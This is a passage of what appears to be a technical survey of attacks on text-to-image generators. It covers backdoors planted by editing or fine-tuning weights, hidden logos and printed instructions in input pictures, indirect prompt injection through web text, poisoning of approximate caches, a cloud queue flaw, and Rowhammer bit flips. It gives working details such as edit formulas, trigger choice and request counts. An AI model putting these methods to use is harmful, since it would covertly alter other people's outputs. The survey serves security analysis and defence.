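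Real words do overlap. For example, the vector x = (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the trigger. The original matrix leaves x unchanged, but the edited one sends it to about (0.05, 1.35). In Wang, Guo and colleagues' main example, the trigger is "beautiful cat", and without further precautions either "beautiful" or "cat" alone could set off the backdoor.

They therefore add the words of the trigger phrase to a protected list. For each protected embedding p, they add a term to the quantity to minimise, ‖W\*p − Wp‖², which penalises any change in the matrix's output for that word. If (0.6, 0.8) is on the list, the new matrix sends it to about (0.53, 0.87), much closer to its original output, and still sends the trigger to about (0.13, 0.87).

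But this also moves the vector (0, 1), which the simple edit left unchanged, to about (0.56, 0.44). With only two dimensions, the matrix can't give every vector the intended output. Each token's embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 numbers, which leaves far more, but still limited, room to change some outputs without disturbing others.

### How well the edit works

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edit took about a second and used no training data. It changed 19.2 million weights, or 2.2% of the UNet. Wang, Guo and colleagues then generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat", and all of them showed a zebra, the edit's target.

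Ordinary pictures stayed about as good as before. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, went from 16.16 to 16.29. The score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts went from 26.33 to 26.31. However, the edited model was unusable when λ was set to 0.001 instead of the usual 1.

EvilEdit's 100% success rate comes from a single prompt wording. The rate might fall with more prompts, as Naseh and colleagues' rates fell considerably when they switched from one prompt to 300. Wang, Guo and colleagues show the backdoor working in longer prompts, such as one describing a beautiful cat walking on a rooftop, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

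The zebra also replaces the user's request, but the method could probably force a bias instead if the attacker chose a target like "old doctor" for the trigger "doctor". The formula follows earlier work by Orgad and colleagues on changing how a model depicts a concept by default, which is very close to what forced bias requires. But Wang, Guo and colleagues did not measure bias rates, so their results don't show how reliably a doctor would appear old or how often the rest of the picture would also change.

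The backdoor survived some further fine-tuning, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. The introduction reports a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps, a later passage reports up to 80%, and the accompanying chart runs to 15,000 steps.

### Triggers defined by meaning

The trigger "beautiful cat" works only if the user types those words, but in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a backdoor that responds to a described scene in almost any wording. One trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Both "This kitty in the backyard suddenly chased after a tiny butterfly" and a sentence about a cat pursuing a butterfly across the yard activate the backdoor.

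This is possible because the encoder gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, and the key and value matrices preserve that similarity. If two embeddings differ by at most ε, their keys differ by at most ε times the norm of the key matrix. An edit that redirects one wording therefore tends to redirect similar wordings too.

Chen and colleagues wrote 11 versions of the trigger scene and trained the key and value matrices for 800 steps, so that each version produced the keys and values of the target prompt. They then tested the backdoor on 100 new versions written by GPT-5. All 100 activated it in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an average of 99.8% did in SDXL over repeated runs. This test is more demanding than EvilEdit's, which used a single prompt.

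It is difficult to stop the backdoor from activating on prompts that only partly match its trigger. Without a countermeasure, incomplete versions of the scene activated it 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. Chen and colleagues cut those rates to 3.0% and 5.7% by also training the edited model to treat fragments of the trigger sentences as the original model did.

Those low figures are for fragments of the kind that the training was meant to protect. For complete prompts with one element missing, the leakage was often worse:

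| Missing from the scene | False activations, SD 1.5 | False activations, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Setting | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Nothing, but a related scene instead | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Everything (unrelated prompt) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

So an SDXL user who asks for some other animal chasing a butterfly in a garden could quite easily set off the backdoor, much as professors became women when only half of the trigger was present. These accidental activations give a tester more chances to find the tampering.

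The edit also changed ordinary pictures more than EvilEdit did. Chen and colleagues gave the clean and tampered models the same ordinary prompts. The average visual difference from the clean model's pictures was 0.33 for their attack and 0.19 for EvilEdit. The matching score fell from 26.44 to 25.32.

Innocent users are more likely to supply a trigger if it doesn't depend on exact wording, but few people ask for the very specific scene in this test, a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. A trigger built on a more common scene, such as a doctor reading, which many people might ask for, would reach more users, and presumably so would its leakage.

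### Several backdoors in one model

People who publish models online often start from someone else's, so a popular model may be modified by many people in succession. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, studied what happens when several of those people add backdoors. In their main test, eight attackers altered a model one after another. Together they added between 50 and 500 pairs of concepts, such as sunglasses and a sandwich, so that the model would draw a sandwich instead of sunglasses when a trigger word was present.

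With existing attacks, the backdoors damaged one another as well as the model. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from LAION, as judged by people:

| Attack | Concept pairs | Triggered prompts that gave the target | Ordinary prompts drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 100% | 18.7 |
| EvilEdit | 50 | 78.3% | 60.1% | 40.1 |
| EvilEdit | 500 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 80.9 |
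| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 50 | 74.2% | 91.3% | 21.4 |
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 500 | 62.7% | 80.8% | 22.5 |
| Hydra | 50 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 18.9 |
| Hydra | 500 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 20.1 |

The small example above explains much of EvilEdit's decline. Each edit shifts every embedding that overlaps with its trigger, and over hundreds of edits these shifts add up, both for ordinary words and for the triggers of earlier backdoors. The EvilEdit paper reports a 99.5% success rate in tests with five backdoors in one model, but warns that adding more would eventually make the model unusable.

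Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of interference. Attackers who don't know about each other may give one word several incompatible targets, so the training updates for that word conflict. The cross-attention for different concepts may also come to overlap, so the denoiser can no longer match each word to its part of the picture. Researchers call the resulting collapse in quality "implosion".

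Wang, Zhang and colleagues' Hydra attack limits the interference mainly through its choice of triggers. A search program tries rare words and keeps those that move a concept towards its target without disturbing other concepts. Hydra then fine-tunes both the text encoder and the denoiser on poisoned and ordinary pairs. The training data also include prompts that contain a trigger word but keep their ordinary picture, so that the word has no effect outside its assigned concept. With random triggers and the same training, the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time, but the model drew only 45.3% of ordinary prompts correctly.

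Later attacks also weaken Hydra. Its success rate dropped from 98.8% to 89.2% when five other attacks followed it, but was 97.9% when it came last. Ordinary fine-tuning gradually weakened it too, so people who fine-tune a published model can reduce the backdoor's effect without knowing it is there.

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. EvilEdit's results are identical to the decimal on three different sets of prompts, which is very unlikely if they were measured separately. On ImageNet, one of the other sets, Hydra's accuracy on ordinary prompts rose from 62.5% with 50 pairs to 91.6% with 500, although interference should have lowered it. The human ratings cover 100 images per model, with one judge for each image. The general finding probably still holds, because EvilEdit's decline is large and has a clear explanation, but the exact rates may not be accurate.

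### The methods side by side

| Method | Access | Data | Time | Success rate | Effect on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete captions | Ability to add training pairs, or to fine-tune and republish the model | 400 poisoned pairs, plus 400 ordinary ones per trigger word | 50 passes through the data on SDXL | 47–81% on varied prompts (clean model: 7–44%) | Matching scores nearly unchanged; bias leaks to prompts with one trigger word |
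| BadBlocks | Control of fine-tuning | 20,000 samples in the timing test | About 7 hours | Over 99.8% | FID 17.98 → 18.78 on SD 1.5 |
| EvilEdit | Read and write access to the weights | None | About 1 second | 100% on one prompt | FID 16.16 → 16.29 |
| Trigger defined by meaning | Read and write access to the weights | 11 wordings of the trigger, fragments of them and a target prompt | 800 training steps | 100% on 100 new wordings (SD 1.5) | FID 24.49 → 23.83, but prompts match less well |
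| Hydra | Control of fine-tuning | Poisoned and ordinary pairs for 50–500 concept pairs | Two stages of 5 passes each | 97.5–98.8% on LAION prompts | FID 18.7 → 18.9–20.1 |

Success means forced bias only in the first row, which looks like the weakest attack. In the other rows, the attacker replaces what the user asked for, which is easier to do consistently but also easier to notice. The incomplete captions are also the only method here that an outsider can use without touching the model.

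The times aren't comparable across papers. Wang, Guo and colleagues timed the Rickrolling attack at 64 seconds, while Wu and colleagues report 3.2 hours for one pass of training with the same attack. The FID values also start from different baselines because each group chose its own test captions. Only the change within a row is informative.

All of these results come from laboratory tests in which the researchers made the tampered models themselves and used public data, without real users. Most of the models are also getting old. Naseh and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL, and Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0. EvilEdit's own tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the tests of triggers defined by meaning added SDXL. Only Hydra's tests included a more recent design, Stable Diffusion 3.5, on which its success rate was 94.7%. None of the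 experiments covered FLUX, Qwen-Image or a closed commercial service.

Fine-tuning should carry over to newer models fairly well, because it works on any network that learns from captioned pictures, and Hydra's result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 suggests the same. Direct editing seems less likely to carry over, although Wang, Guo and colleagues say that EvilEdit can work on any text-to-image diffusion model because it only edits cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use diffusion transformers, which process text and image together and update both at each layer. EvilEdit's formula uses the text encoder's original output for every matrix, but in these models only the first layer receives that output unchanged. An attacker would need a different calculation for the later layers, or would have to use training instead.

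## Can an attacker force outputs without changing the model?

An attacker can alter another person's picture without changing any weights or settings on the victim's system. A generator also processes data that isn't part of the installed system, such as a photo a user wants to edit, text a language model has fetched from a web page, or partial results from another customer's request. If an attacker controls any of that data, comparing the model files with a trusted copy won't reveal the attack.

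### A hidden logo in an input picture

People often generate a picture with one service and edit it with another. The branding attack by Sun and colleagues exploits this. The attacker controls the source of the first picture, by running an image site or publishing a tampered model, but can't change the editing model or choose the user's instructions. The victim doesn't have to use the attacker's site, since someone else may post the picture online.

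To hide a logo, the attacker's site changes the red, green and blue values of the pixels inside its outline by 2. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a dark grey of (40, 40, 40) becomes (42, 42, 42). By a standard measure of human perception, this change was invisible for all six logos tested, while a change of 4 was visible. Sun and colleagues didn't check this with human viewers.

The tested editing models regenerate the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change, so a faint pattern in the background can influence a new object. If the user asks for a car and the background contains a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, the editor may draw a Mercedes.

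The attack works best when the request is related to the logo. In a preliminary test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's editing model, the Mercedes logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the request was to add a car, but in only 4% when it was to add a bag.

The background also has to be plain, because the editor rarely reproduced the logo when the picture had many colours. The attacker's site therefore extends the user's prompt to request a minimalist composition with a lot of empty space. Sun and colleagues say users won't notice, because the pictures still contain what they asked for. That seems optimistic, since regular users might notice that the subject keeps appearing in a corner.

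### How often the logo appears

The main test used four well-known logos and two invented ones, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. FLUX.1-dev made the first picture, and either Gemini or OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 edited it. These are the shares of edited pictures in which another AI model found the logo:

| Source of the hidden logo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's image site | 52.3% | 36.5% |
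| Tampered model, all planted logos | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Tampered model, only logos invisible before editing | 31.2% | 33.2% |

Without the attack, the logos appeared in an average of 2.7% of pictures in the image-site test and almost never in the tampered-model test. The effect is therefore large, and it occurs in two commercial products that the attacker did not modify.

The rates given earlier, 44.4% for the image site and 32.2% for the tampered model, are averages across the two editors. The tampered model looks much less effective mainly because its rate excludes logos that a user could have seen before editing.

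The results for the tampered model also cover only pictures in which it had planted a logo, which it didn't always do, so the share of all its pictures that end up with a brand is probably lower than the 43–44% in the table. Both tests used only editing requests that were highly relevant to the logo, and a hidden Mercedes badge, for example, would rarely affect users who never ask for a car.

Publishing a tampered model is also harder than running an image site. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model either failed to learn such a faint logo or drew it conspicuously. Sun and colleagues first trained the model to draw plain layouts, then taught it an exaggerated version of the logo and gradually made the logo fainter.

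The paper also tests a defence that cleans the picture before editing. One model finds the plain background areas and another repaints them, so the defender doesn't need to know which logo to look for. The reported success rates are 87.4% against the image site and 92.3% against the tampered model. These rates overstate the defence's effect because any picture without a logo counts as a success. With Gemini, 47.7% of the pictures from the attacker's site had no logo even without the defence. The defence therefore reduced the share with a logo from about 52% to 13%, which is still a big improvement, although the user gets a repainted background.

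### Words printed in a picture

An attacker can also add ordinary writing to the input picture. In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed single words on portraits and gave the portraits to four image generators with a prompt that asked only for an old film photo look. The generators were UnCLIP, the design behind DALL-E 2, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, each with IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets them take a picture as input.

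All four use CLIP to turn the input picture into an embedding, and the word "hat" written in the picture can move that embedding towards those of pictures of hats. The generator then receives the embedding as part of the request.

The word "hat" raised the average similarity between the output and the idea of a hat from about 17.4 to 22.6. "Glasses" had a slightly larger effect, while "tired" and other adjectives raised the score by only 1.0 to 1.4. Lettering at 10 points had almost no effect, but at 15 points it worked on all four generators.

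These scores show that the writing affected the output, but not how often a hat appeared, so they can't be compared with the bias rates that Naseh and colleagues measured. CLIP might also score a picture as more hat-like just because the generator copied the word "hat" into it.

The test words for forced bias were "African" and "Asian". The test set also included portraits with nearly black writing on black borders. Someone who downloaded one of these pictures would probably miss the writing.

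*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by much of the same team. It replaces the single words with instructions such as "make the character African" and adds two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina. It reports that printed instructions can steer both open and commercial models.

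### Prompt injection

This kind of printed instruction is a form of prompt injection, in which someone gets a language model to treat part of its input as an instruction (CWE-1427 in the Common Weakness Enumeration). This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions together with everyone else's text and can't reliably tell them apart.

When a language model rewords the prompt before the image is generated, someone who can manipulate that model can change the picture. Alt and colleagues therefore consider such image generators about as vulnerable to prompt injection as language models themselves. Prompt injection leaves the operator's instructions intact, unlike the system prompt edits described earlier. A generator that only has a simple text encoder such as CLIP has no operator's instructions to override.

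Users who inject instructions into their own prompts normally affect only their own pictures. The danger to other people comes from indirect prompt injection, where the instruction is in material from a third party. Alt and colleagues give the example of a 20-page datasheet for a mobile game, with a sentence in the middle instructing language models to recommend the game as exciting and cheap. Teenagers who ask a language model to search a gaming forum then get that recommendation, although similar games are free.

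The same trick could work on pictures. Suppose a user wants a poster of a new stadium, and the language model looks up the stadium online. A web page it reads could contain white text on a white background with an instruction to put a certain soft drink in every spectator's hand. If the language model included this in its description, the image generator would draw the drinks while working correctly.

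Even so, the January 2025 edition of the guide by Alt and colleagues lists indirect prompt injection as a risk only for text. In a footnote, they say that it can also happen with image generators, but that there was no known realistic scenario in which the generated image itself caused harm. The 2025 tests by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this judgement was too reassuring, since a person could easily download a picture with a hidden instruction and ask a service to restyle it. The branding attack is similar, although its hidden logo isn't an instruction.

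Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says the guide is continuously updated. The agency has also issued advice on defending language models. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) summarises this advice as practical countermeasures combined with a robust system design. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the agency warns that even the leading providers struggle to stop attacks hidden in websites, emails and code files. An image service that relies on the same kind of language model would have the same difficulty.

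The argument that attackers can force outputs through retrieved text is convincing, but the evidence is weaker than for input pictures. Neither Alt and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured how often a hidden line on a web page changes a user's image.

### Reusing another customer's unfinished picture

Some systems save computation by starting a new picture from a partly finished one, a method called approximate caching. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) shows how one customer can use it to put logos in other customers' pictures.

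The system first compares the prompt's embedding with those of earlier prompts. If one is similar enough, the system starts from a latent z(k) saved partway through that earlier run instead of from random noise, and carries out only the remaining k steps with the new prompt. Prompts don't have to be nearly identical to match. In NIRVANA, an Adobe caching system that the researchers rebuilt for their tests, a cosine similarity of 0.65 is enough.

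NIRVANA can skip up to half of the steps, so the first 15 steps of a 30-step run may come from a stranger's prompt. Those early steps largely determine the layout and can also fix some of the objects. If the stranger's prompt described a Nike logo, the logo may appear in the new user's image even though that user never mentioned it.

The attacker needs only an ordinary account, but has to find prompts that other people's requests are likely to match. A matched prompt takes less time, so the attacker can learn about the cache by timing the responses. On a fast data-centre GPU, skipping a tenth of the steps made FLUX 0.92 seconds faster. Pictures that start from the same saved latent also resemble one another, so the attacker can group the matches and use each group to reconstruct approximately what the earlier user's prompt was.

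The attacker then adds a logo to the reconstructed prompt while keeping it as similar as possible to the original. Let S_p be the new embedding's similarity to the original prompt and S_logo its similarity to the logo. The method minimises

(1 − S_p)² + (1 − S_logo)²

The first term keeps the prompt close to what real users type, and the second keeps the logo in it. The attacker turns the result back into words and submits it as a normal request. NIRVANA saves a new entry only when the prompt matches nothing in the cache, so the attacker may have to resubmit the prompt until the system deletes the matching entry.

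### How far the planted logos spread

Sun, Jie and Liu planted 50 prompts for each of six logos, then replayed prompts that real users had written, of the kind collected in DiffusionDB and Lexica.

| Generator and user prompts | Requests that reused a planted entry | Pictures with the logo | Share of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, DiffusionDB | 3,646 | 2,104 | 58% |
| FLUX, Lexica | 1,226 | 863 | 70% |
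| Stable Diffusion 3, DiffusionDB | 4,931 | 1,360 | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Lexica | 838 | 180 | 21% |

In the DiffusionDB test, about 0.2% of the million prompts produced a picture with a planted logo when the model was FLUX. The attacker had planted only 300 entries, so each one marked about seven pictures on average. Stable Diffusion 3 often lost the logo during the remaining steps, probably because it is worse at drawing logos even when the prompt asks for one.

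Adding the logo's name to a stolen prompt at random also worked, marking 1,580 pictures in the first of these tests. The more careful method marked more because more requests matched its prompts, not because the logo survived more often.

The preparation takes many requests. Reconstructing one prompt took a median of 4,385 requests, which would mean roughly 220,000 for 50 prompts. When the attacker reconstructed 11 prompts in one round, the number fell to as few as 874 requests per prompt. Even at that rate, the attacker would send about 44,000 requests for 50 prompts to mark 2,104 pictures. This would be a poor way to advertise on a service that charges for every image. An attacker might avoid many of these requests by guessing what people will ask for, but Sun, Jie and Liu did not test this.

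The attacker doesn't have to be online when the victim makes a request, because a planted entry can stay in the cache for a long time. In a related test, entries with unusual words lasted up to 44 hours, even though normal users' requests rarely matched them.

The experiments covered logos but not age, sex or ethnicity. An attacker could try to plant a picture of a bald president writing a letter so that presidents in other users' images would also be bald. This seems feasible because the early steps can preserve objects as well as layout, but the later steps might restore the hair.

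Sun, Jie and Liu suggest choosing at random among several suitable entries, filtering out logos, and slowing down accounts that send very many requests. They did not measure how well these defences work. They ran the attacks on their own copy of NIRVANA, so no real users received altered pictures, and they told NIRVANA's developers about the risks. They don't report a fix or show that any commercial service is vulnerable.

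### The shared queue at Replicate

Researchers have demonstrated a different failure to separate users on Replicate, a commercial platform that runs AI models for its customers, including models they upload. Requests passed through a central queue, which held each customer's input, information about the customer, and the address for notifications about the result.

*The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers from the cloud security company Wiz reached this queue in 2024. Uploading a malicious model gave them control of the container (an isolated software environment) where Replicate ran it. The container shared a network connection with a trusted Replicate program that communicated with the queue. The researchers could use that connection to send the queue their own commands without knowing its password.

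They then intercepted a request from another account they owned. Their server received the prompt and the finished output, and they showed that the server could change the output. They did not do this to any real customer, but the queue served many, and Wiz says an attacker could have read and altered other people's prompts and results.

This method does not depend on the type of model the victim uses. With an image generator, the attacker could change the request to add an attribute to the prompt, or change the result to replace the whole picture. The attacker would not need to find similar prompts or rely on a logo surviving denoising.

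Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) explains that the attack required both low-level access to the shared network and unencrypted internal traffic. Replicate already knew it should encrypt the traffic but believed that container isolation gave it more time. It had overlooked that the customer's model and the trusted program shared a network.

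Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. On 2 February, Replicate removed the network privileges that the attack needed, and by 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from the model containers. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Wiz later found another way to reach the central queue. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in Nvidia's software for giving containers access to a GPU. A malicious container could escape its isolation and read files on its host machine, where the researchers found a password for the queue. An attacker with the password could connect directly, so the encryption did not prevent access.

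Ben-Sasson and Riancho say an attacker using this second route could access and interfere with prompts and results. Nvidia fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2 of its software, and Wiz worked with Replicate on its side of the problem. The researchers recommend that companies not rely on containers alone to keep customers apart.

Replicate's customers were never supposed to reach the shared queue, so the company could block their access without making the service worse. Approximate caching is harder to secure because it saves time by reusing work done for one customer to serve another. An operator could match each customer's prompts only against their own earlier ones, which would stop strangers from marking their pictures, but the system would find fewer matches and save less computation.

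## Can hardware faults change a model while it is running?

An operating system stops one customer's program from writing to another's memory, but both programs' data may be on the same chip. The Rowhammer attack uses electrical interference inside that chip to change the other customer's data. Researchers have used it to put backdoors into running image classifiers (networks that name what a picture shows) and to ruin others completely. A search for similar tests on diffusion models found none, so the likely effect on image generators must be inferred.

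### How hammering flips bits

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, explain that repeatedly opening one row makes nearby rows leak faster. Some cells then lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip.

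The attacker reads only their own data and needs only an ordinary user's rights. But they must be able to run programs on the victim's machine, and the part of the model they want to change must be in memory cells whose bits can be flipped.

A memory fault does not change the model file on disk, so the file will match a trusted checksum before the model is loaded and again after a restart. A check between those times may read a cached copy that the operating system keeps in memory, and should fail if that copy has been altered. Tol and colleagues altered such a copy, and the operating system, which had no record of the change, kept supplying it to any program that opened the file. Once a program has copied the weights to a GPU, however, a bit flip in the GPU's memory changes neither the file nor the cached copy.

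### What one bit does to a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number E, and 23 bits for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f)

For 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and f is 0. Flipping the first bit of E changes it to 254, which makes the number 2^127.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
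| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 1.5 is even more damaging, because it changes E to 255, which the floating-point standard reserves for infinity and "not a number". Here the result is "not a number". Any sum that includes "not a number" is also "not a number", so the fault can spread through the whole calculation. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026), a paper on language models, incorrectly gives the result of this flip as about 3.1 × 10^38.

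Many generators use 16-bit numbers to save memory. In the usual 16-bit format, the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still disastrous. But ten of the 16 bits belong to the fraction, so a random flip will probably do little. Some models store their weights as 8-bit integers, where a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 of the 255 steps between its lowest and highest values.

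### Backdoors in running classifiers

In theory, flipping a few bits is enough to control a classifier. In *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) made a network misclassify one chosen picture every time with an average of 7.37 flips, and barely affected its other answers. However, they assumed that the attacker could flip any bit in memory.

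Real memory is much harder to manipulate. Tol and colleagues hammered 128 megabytes of it and could flip only 0.036% of the cells. Computers handle memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. If an attack needs one particular bit in a page to flip, this much memory will almost certainly contain a suitable page. The chance of finding one falls to about 3% if the attack needs two particular bits in the same page, and to about 0.003% if it needs three.

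Tol and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor that needs at most one bit flip per memory page. Their main target was ResNet-20, a small ten-class image classifier with 8-bit weights. They optimised the flips together with the trigger, a small patch in the corner of the picture. Flipping ten of the 2.2 million bits made the running model put 92.67% of patched pictures in the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. An older method needed 44 flips but could make only one of them on this memory, and its success rate was 4.71%.

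Larger models needed many more flips. For ResNet-50, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, the method used 1,475 flips and lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

OneFlip (2025) reduced the requirement to a single bit flip in a 32-bit weight, which is enough to backdoor some models, according to *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026). But hammering a page also flips other weak bits in it, and with 32-bit weights one unwanted flip in an exponent can wreck the model. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested OneFlip on three memory modules. With ResNet-20, it worked well on the module with the fewest weak pages, but on the module with the most, its success rate was 66.7% and the model's ordinary accuracy was only 64.2%. *ROBBIN* presents a competing attack and used the same trigger for both methods, so OneFlip might do better with its own settings.

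ROBBIN incorporates the unwanted flips into the attack. The attacker first maps every bit that hammering flips on a particular memory module, then tries different placements of the model's pages and keeps the placements that strengthen the backdoor without reducing accuracy too much. The attack therefore uses more flips than OneFlip but works more consistently.

| Attack | Hardware | Models | Bits flipped | Success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
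|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Knock | Processor with DDR4 memory | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 10 | 92.7% | 89.0% (91.8% before) |
| ROBBIN | Three DDR4 modules from different makers | ResNet-20 and VGG-16, 8-bit | 70–434 | About 90% | Above 83% (about 91–94% before) |
| BridgeHammer | One Intel processor with built-in graphics | ResNet-20, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, 8-bit and 32-bit | 70–1,701 | 84.4–90.2% | 82.8–91.5% (90.5–96.1% before) |

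The success rates overstate what the bit flips achieve, because the patch alone can fool an undamaged model. On one module, ROBBIN's success rate for ResNet-20 was 95% with 8-bit weights and 90% with 32-bit weights. When Roy and colleagues kept the model out of the weak pages, the rates fell to 62% and 49%, the same as the patch achieved on an undamaged model. Subtracting these baselines, as is also necessary when measuring forced bias, shows that the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points.

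BridgeHammer extends ROBBIN to processors whose built-in graphics unit shares the main memory, so bit flips caused by a program on the processor also affect a model running on the graphics unit. The attacker has to pause the victim's program twice, once to move the weights to weak pages and once to hammer them. This is hard to do on Linux, where an ordinary account can normally pause only its own programs. An attacker who already uses the victim's account may be able to edit the model or its settings directly, so hammering would mainly help to hide the change.

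Wang, Roy and Fei could detect their own attack by computing a checksum of the weights in memory just before the model's first use. The checksum took 206 milliseconds for 24.3 megabytes of weights. At that speed, checking Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 16-bit weights would take about 17 seconds. A single check at startup would miss any later bit flips.

### Graphics cards and error correction

Most image generators run on graphics cards with their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer can work on this memory too. They found eight bits they could flip on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that is also available in the cloud. They used four of these to attack five classifiers with 16-bit weights and 1,000 classes.

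Two of the four bit flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. One of these reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to below 0.1%, no better than guessing. The other two hit the fraction, and accuracy stayed at 71.2%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. But with one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all accuracy.

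The conditions favoured the attacker. Attacker and victim took turns on the same card, and the memory-management software immediately gave the victim whatever space the attacker had released. Error-correcting code (ECC) was off; when on, it stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flip and detect two in the same small block. The researchers found no flips on a data-centre A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

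The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia responded by urging customers to turn ECC on. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which seems a reasonable tradeoff on a shared card.

That advice held for about a year. The next attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, used bit flips to take over the computer but didn't cause enough of them to get past ECC. Then *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much more intense way to hammer. GPUHammer had produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. Without ECC, GPUThor produced about 114,000 on the same type of card and 378,000 on an RTX A5000.

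With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. When the team turned on ECC on the A6000 and hammered four banks (sections of its memory), they got 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair. These errors came about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. Once, three flips in one block caused ECC to make a false repair, and the corrupted data remained in use.

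After about four days of preparation, the team also used such errors to gain full administrator rights on the host computer. An intruder with those rights can replace weights, prompt templates or anything else without further hammering, which makes this a greater danger to an image generator than the flips themselves. The team did not alter a model's weights with ECC on. Doing so would be difficult, because ECC would repair the isolated flips that GPUHammer relied on.

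GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested cards that have high-bandwidth memory, the type in Nvidia's A100 and H100, or on those with some newer kinds of graphics memory. Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. No CVE had been assigned when OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, passed the notice to its security contacts. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, Nvidia advises keeping ECC on, isolating the host's memory from devices such as the GPU, watching for memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. ECC is still worth having because it repairs single flips and turns most others into visible crashes.

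### From classifiers to image generators

Random bit flips should also damage image generators, because their weights use the same number formats. The denoiser uses its weights at every step, so one enormous weight would disturb the latent repeatedly, probably until the image was noise or blank. A similar fault in the decoder could have the same result. Users would notice either fault, and reloading the model would fix it. Many other flips would have no visible effect.

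Experiments on language models are relevant to image generators that use one to rewrite or encode prompts. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* flips bits to make a language model repeat itself until it reaches its output limit, which could delay every image request waiting on that model. *Invisible Hands* (2025) aims to steer a language model's output even when the attacker knows only its architecture, not its weights. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) finds that a drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe a flip's effects. The attacks on text encoders and denoisers showed that image-quality scores have the same limitation.

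Controlled bias is much harder. A classifier's backdoor only has to change the output label, and the patch the attacker adds to the input causes much of that change. To make an image generator draw presidents as bald, the bit flips would have to change one detail while keeping the rest of the picture coherent, and they would have to work on ordinary prompts, without a patch.

The changes would also have to be in places where the attacker can flip bits. Even the 768 numbers that *Minimal, Local, and Robust* edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4 take up only 3,072 bytes in 32-bit form. They would fit within a single page of memory, and Tol and colleagues could count on only one chosen flip per page. An attacker would need to find a different edit, spread thinly over many pages. Fine-tuning and direct editing of the denoiser, as in BadBlocks and EvilEdit, change millions of weights, far more than the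 number of bits any of these attacks has flipped.

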